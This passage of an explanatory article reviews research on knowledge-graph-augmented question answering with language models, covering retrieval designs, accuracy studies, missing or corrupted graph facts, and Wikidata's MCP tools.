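In the simplest design, a program finds the names in the question, retrieves triples close to them in the graph and adds these to the prompt as text. Exactness can be lost at this stage, because the program has to leave out most of the graph and may omit triples the answer needs. For the question about Turing Award winners born in Latin America, one step from the award leads to the winners and a second leads to their birthplaces. If the program stops after one step, the model has to supply every birthplace from memory. Even with all the right triples in the prompt, the model has to do the joining and counting itself, and it may miss some matches.

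A second design gives the model the graph as a tool. The model searches for identifiers and runs queries, while the database does the joining and counting. Those operations stay exact, but the model can write the wrong query, answer from memory without using the tool, or miscopy the result. If it copies each of 200 names correctly 99.9% of the time, the whole list will be right only 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). A program can avoid copying errors by showing the user the database's table next to the model's explanation.

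The third design is a router, a program that sends each question either to the graph or to the language model. Here the choice itself can go wrong. Suppose half of all questions ask for lists, which the graph system gets right 80% of the time and the model 30%. The other half concern things that only texts describe, which the model gets right 90% of the time and the graph system never. Sending everything to the model gives 60% right answers. If the router chooses correctly for a share r of each kind, it does better when

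$$85r + 15(1 - r) > 60, \qquad \text{so when} \quad r > 0.64.$$

With these invented figures, even a mediocre router would help. But some questions need both systems, like the one about why New Zealand lost the rugby final. A router could also try the graph first and use the model only if the query returns nothing. That would handle many gaps in the graph, but it would miss a wrong query that returns a plausible result.

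*Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems that check a model's draft answer against a graph. Such a check has to follow the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the graph may still be true.

### Do triples in the prompt make answers more accurate?

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, had two small models judge 300 claims about things in DBpedia. Each model judged the claims first from memory and then with every triple directly connected to the things in the claim, about 37 triples on average. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose 12.67 points, from 71.67% to 84.33%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose 9.33 points, from 74.67% to 84.00%. With only 300 claims, the true gains could be about six points larger or smaller.

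Some of the improvement may not come from the triples. The prompt with triples also included ten worked examples, while the prompt for answering from memory had only the claim.

The gain was largest for claims that something has a certain property, where GPT-4o-mini improved from 57% to 91%. For claims that require linking several triples, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73% with and without the triples. The researchers suggest that the necessary links may have been missing, since the prompt contained only triples one step away. Adding the triples corrected 49 of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong judgements but made 21 correct ones wrong.

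When given triples, GPT-4.1-mini rejected 94% of the false claims but accepted only 70% of the true ones. This could happen if the model often took a missing triple as proof that a claim was false. It cited specific triples for every judgement, which makes its answers easier to check, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not test whether the cited triples supported its judgements.

Neither model was trained to reason before answering. A stronger model would probably use the triples better, but it would also get more claims right from memory, so the gain from adding them could be larger or smaller.

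Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested longer answers. They used a language model to write 850 open-ended questions, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. For each question, they collected all the DBpedia triples within two steps of the things it mentions, 8,213 on average, and cut these to 152. A program then selected the most relevant facts and added them to the prompt as separate triples, as chains of linked triples, or as one connected piece of the graph.

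Software scored each answer by splitting it into individual statements and checking each one against Wikipedia or Google search results. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's statements that these sources supported.

| Added to the prompt | Supported by Wikipedia | Supported by Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia text | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
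| Chains of triples | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Connected piece of the graph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

Adding graph facts raises the score by about 20 points when answers are checked against Wikipedia, but only 8 when they are checked against Google. DBpedia takes its data from Wikipedia, so a model that repeats DBpedia's facts will do well on the Wikipedia check. The Google figures are a better guide to how much accuracy improved. Both measures are forms of precision, so a model can score well by repeating the supplied facts even if it leaves out important ones.

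The better models in this study improved about as much as the weaker ones. Given the connected piece of the graph, all five models, from the small Gemma 2 9B to GPT-4o, gained 19 to 23 points on the Wikipedia measure. But even GPT-4o is now several generations old, and it started at only 55%. A current model would probably start higher and have less to gain.

### What happens when the model can explore a graph?

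Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 510 hard questions. One question required listing every battle between the Dutch and the English in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and its victor. The model answered the questions in three ways: from memory, with a text search over Wikipedia passages, and with that search plus graph tools.

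The graph linked Wikipedia articles to their sections, paragraphs and related articles. Unlike Wikidata or DBpedia, it had no triples about battles or victors. The model could look up an article by title, see its section headings and summary box, and then read only the sections it selected. The researchers had written all the queries in advance, so the model never wrote its own. In early trials, models had tended not to write queries with more than one step.

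The table gives typical numbers of answers from three runs. They don't always add up to 510.

| Set-up | Fully right | Incomplete but nothing false | Partly or wholly false | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 174 | 86 | 216 | 34 |
| Text search | 59 | 32 | 49 | 362 |
| Text search and graph tools | 145 | 59 | 131 | 175 |

Compared with the model's memory alone, graph tools cut the number of answers containing something false from 216 to 131, or by 39%. On a stricter scale that also counts incomplete answers as wrong, the number fell from 301 to 191, or by 37%. Both reductions are smaller than the one in the paper's abstract, which reports that graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers.

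Most of the drop in false answers came from the model answering fewer questions. Answering from memory, it attempted 476 questions, and 45% of its answers contained something false. With the graph tools, it attempted 335, and 39% of its answers contained something false. That is 85 fewer false answers. At the old rate of 45%, about 152 of the 335 answers would have contained something false, so answering fewer questions accounts for about 64 of the 85, and better answers account for at most 21. The model had instructions to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the information, which probably accounts for many of the questions it didn't attempt.

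The benefit of the graph tools is clearer when they are compared with text search alone. With the graph tools, the model gave more than twice as many fully right answers, and the share of its attempts that contained something false rose only from 35% to 39%. For example, text search missed some of the novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad, so the model undercounted them. It got the number right with the graph tools.

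But the links between articles, the most graph-like part of the system, contributed little to this. The model rarely used them, and it never used the tool for finding a path from one article to another. It mainly searched for titles and passages and read section headings and opening sections. An ordinary collection of documents with tables of contents might have worked nearly as well, and Wedge and colleagues don't claim that a graph database is the only way to do this.

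The result has several other limitations. The collection contained full text only for the articles that the test's questions draw on, which makes searching it easier than searching all of Wikipedia. A language model scored the answers with little human checking. Neo4j, whose graph database the system used, funded the research. Using the tools also took about 41 times as many tokens as answering from memory.

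This experiment best indicates what stronger models will gain. GPT-5.4 gave more fully correct answers from memory than with either kind of search, presumably because it had learned so much from Wikipedia. For well-known public facts, then, a graph may do more to prevent false answers than to add correct ones. This doesn't apply to a company's private records, such as maintenance logs, which no public model has learned, however strong it is.

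### Is a graph better than searching text?

These two studies also compared graph access with text search on the same questions, and graph access did better in both. But neither study tested ordinary web search. Sui and colleagues used an older method that retrieves Wikipedia paragraphs, and they chose only questions that DBpedia could answer. That gave the graph an advantage, yet it beat the text by only two to three points on the Google measure. Wedge and colleagues let the graph tools open whole sections but limited the text search to short passages, even though a modern search agent can open pages too.

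The result can reverse when a model has to write the graph queries itself. On the questions about ambiguous film titles described earlier, GPT-5 found far fewer of the right answers by querying Wikidata than by searching Wikipedia. A graph therefore seems to help most when software has already found the relevant part of it, and much less when the model has to find the identifiers and relations itself.

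### What if the graph is missing a fact?

If a triple is missing, a graph query may return nothing. A combined system usually gives an answer anyway, and the user may not notice that it came from the model's memory.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, removed triples from Freebase and measured the effect on three systems that combine a graph with a language model. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a trained model proposes a series of relations, such as "parent" and then "child" to find someone's brother. A program follows these relations through the graph, and a language model reads the resulting paths and answers. In Think-on-Graph (ToG), the language model explores the graph one step at a time. G-Retriever extracts a small connected piece of the graph and passes it to the model in encoded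 form.

The table shows results on the fairly simple WebQSP questions. The researchers removed either a random 20% of the triples or one triple from a shortest path between the question and its answer.

| System | Full graph | 20% of triples removed | One triple on a path removed | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

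Even an incomplete graph was better than none. For RoG, the full graph added 26 points. Deleting triples at random removed about a sixth of that gain, while deleting one well-chosen triple removed more than two fifths. Real graphs can have either kind of gap, but a question about an obscure person is likely to depend on a triple that nobody has entered.

One question was which country Justin Bieber was born in. Zhou and colleagues removed the triple for Bieber's Canadian nationality but left the triples giving his birthplace as London and placing this London in Canada. All three systems failed. RoG answered "London", which a reader could easily mistake for the English city, and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". A graph query that followed the place of birth to its country would have returned Canada. That query would also have matched the question better than the removed triple, since people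 can be born outside the country of their nationality.

The accuracy figures are a form of recall, measuring how many of the right answers appear in the reply. They don't measure how often a system fills a gap with something false. This could happen with ToG, because it tells the model to answer from memory if it reaches its search limit without finding enough, as Dell'Oro explains in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. Answering from memory may help with popular questions, but the system should tell the user which answers have no supporting graph statement.

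All three systems are old by current standards, and ToG ran on Llama 2. Newer models would probably find more of the alternative routes. But some of the removed facts couldn't be worked out from the rest of the graph, and better reasoning wouldn't recover those.

### What if the graph is wrong?

Dell'Oro's thesis, from the Politecnico di Milano, tested what models do when a graph contradicts what they have learned. Dell'Oro took 1,462 WebQSP questions and replaced the right answers in the graph with false ones, making four versions. In three versions, the changes ranged from slight to comical. For example, years were off by 3, 30 or 100, and a language model invented the false names and places. The fourth version replaced most answers with meaningless eight-character codes.

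The main comparison was between RoG and a related method, Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), in which software blocks any token that would take the model off an existing path in the graph. GCR therefore never proposed a path that wasn't in the graph, whereas 16% of RoG's proposed paths matched nothing there. But in both systems, a general language model then reads the paths and writes the final answer without this restriction.

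The table covers questions that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had answered correctly from memory and for which the system found a path to the false answer.

| False answer in the graph | GCR: gives the graph's answer | GCR: gives its own right answer | RoG: gives the graph's answer | RoG: gives its own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered | 72% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
| Significantly altered | 59% | 13% | 46% | 24% |
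| Comical | 69% | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| Meaningless code | 28% | 28% | 8% | 50% |

Excluding the meaningless codes, the model switched from a right answer to a false one about half to three quarters of the time. The prompts' instruction to rely on the supplied paths probably made this more likely. The full-sized GPT-4.1 did no better, switching 49–76% of the time, but Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions.

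The rows don't add up to 100% because in 17–44% of cases the final answer matched neither the graph nor the right answer. So when two sources conflict, the model can give an answer found in neither. A query engine would have returned the graph's false answer every time, which is no better for the user but easier to trace.

Models should not simply rely less on the graph, because they may then ignore its corrections as well as its errors. When a city elects a new mayor and an editor updates the graph, the new name conflicts with what an older model learned in training, just as a false name would. The model needs evidence about which source is right, such as a date or a reference, and the bare paths in this experiment contained neither.

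Even with the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1-nano using GCR had a correct path for 95% of the questions but answered only 87% correctly. In nearly all the experiments, most errors occurred when the model wrote the final answer, not when the system searched the graph. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the reference answers were incomplete. Of 100 answers from memory that the scoring program had marked wrong, Dell'Oro judged 44 acceptable.

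Sui and colleagues also corrupted their graph, for example by swapping relations or connecting triples to the wrong things. Graph facts still generally improved GPT-4o's answers until about half of the triples had been altered. This test was milder than Dell'Oro's, which changed the answer itself, because random damage leaves many of the relevant facts intact. A graph that is accurate overall can still mislead a model when the fact a user asks about is wrong.

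### Tools that connect assistants to Wikidata

Anyone can now connect an AI assistant to Wikidata. On 1 October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German charity that develops Wikidata's software, opened a database that lets programs search Wikidata by meaning as well as by keyword. It initially supported English, French and Arabic, according to the charity's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). The search only finds likely entries. As Wikidata's *Vector Database* page explains, an application can then fetch the latest statements from Wikidata itself, so the answer can be current even if the search index is older.

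The same month, Wikidata gained a set of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside software. Saadé (2025), who manages AI projects at Wikimedia Deutschland, presented them as a way to reduce invented identifiers and wrong assumptions about Wikidata's structure. Wikidata's *MCP* page lists six tools:

- one searches for items, such as a person or a city
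- one searches for relations
- one lists an item's statements as plain triples
- one gives the full details of an item's statements for a single relation, including qualifiers and references
- one shows what kind of thing an item is
- one runs a SPARQL query

A model can use these tools to explore Wikidata before it writes a query, as GRASP does, so it doesn't have to remember the codes.

Two settings can still lead to wrong answers. The query tool returns at most ten rows unless the model requests more, so a correct query for all Turing Award winners would return only a fraction of them. A query that counts the winners avoids this because the database counts them and returns a single row. The tool that lists plain triples leaves out qualifiers, such as the dates of a marriage, so the model also has to call the tool for full details to get them.

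Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a summary of a 2026 conference session, says that the tools support transparent answers and reduce hallucinations, but it gives no measurements. The description of one add-on on Wikidata's page goes further, claiming "SPARQL = no hallucination". This is true of the rows the database returns, which all come from stored statements, but not of the assistant's answer, because the model may have asked for the wrong relation, received only the first ten rows or added something from memory. A user can check for all three by asking to see the query and its result.
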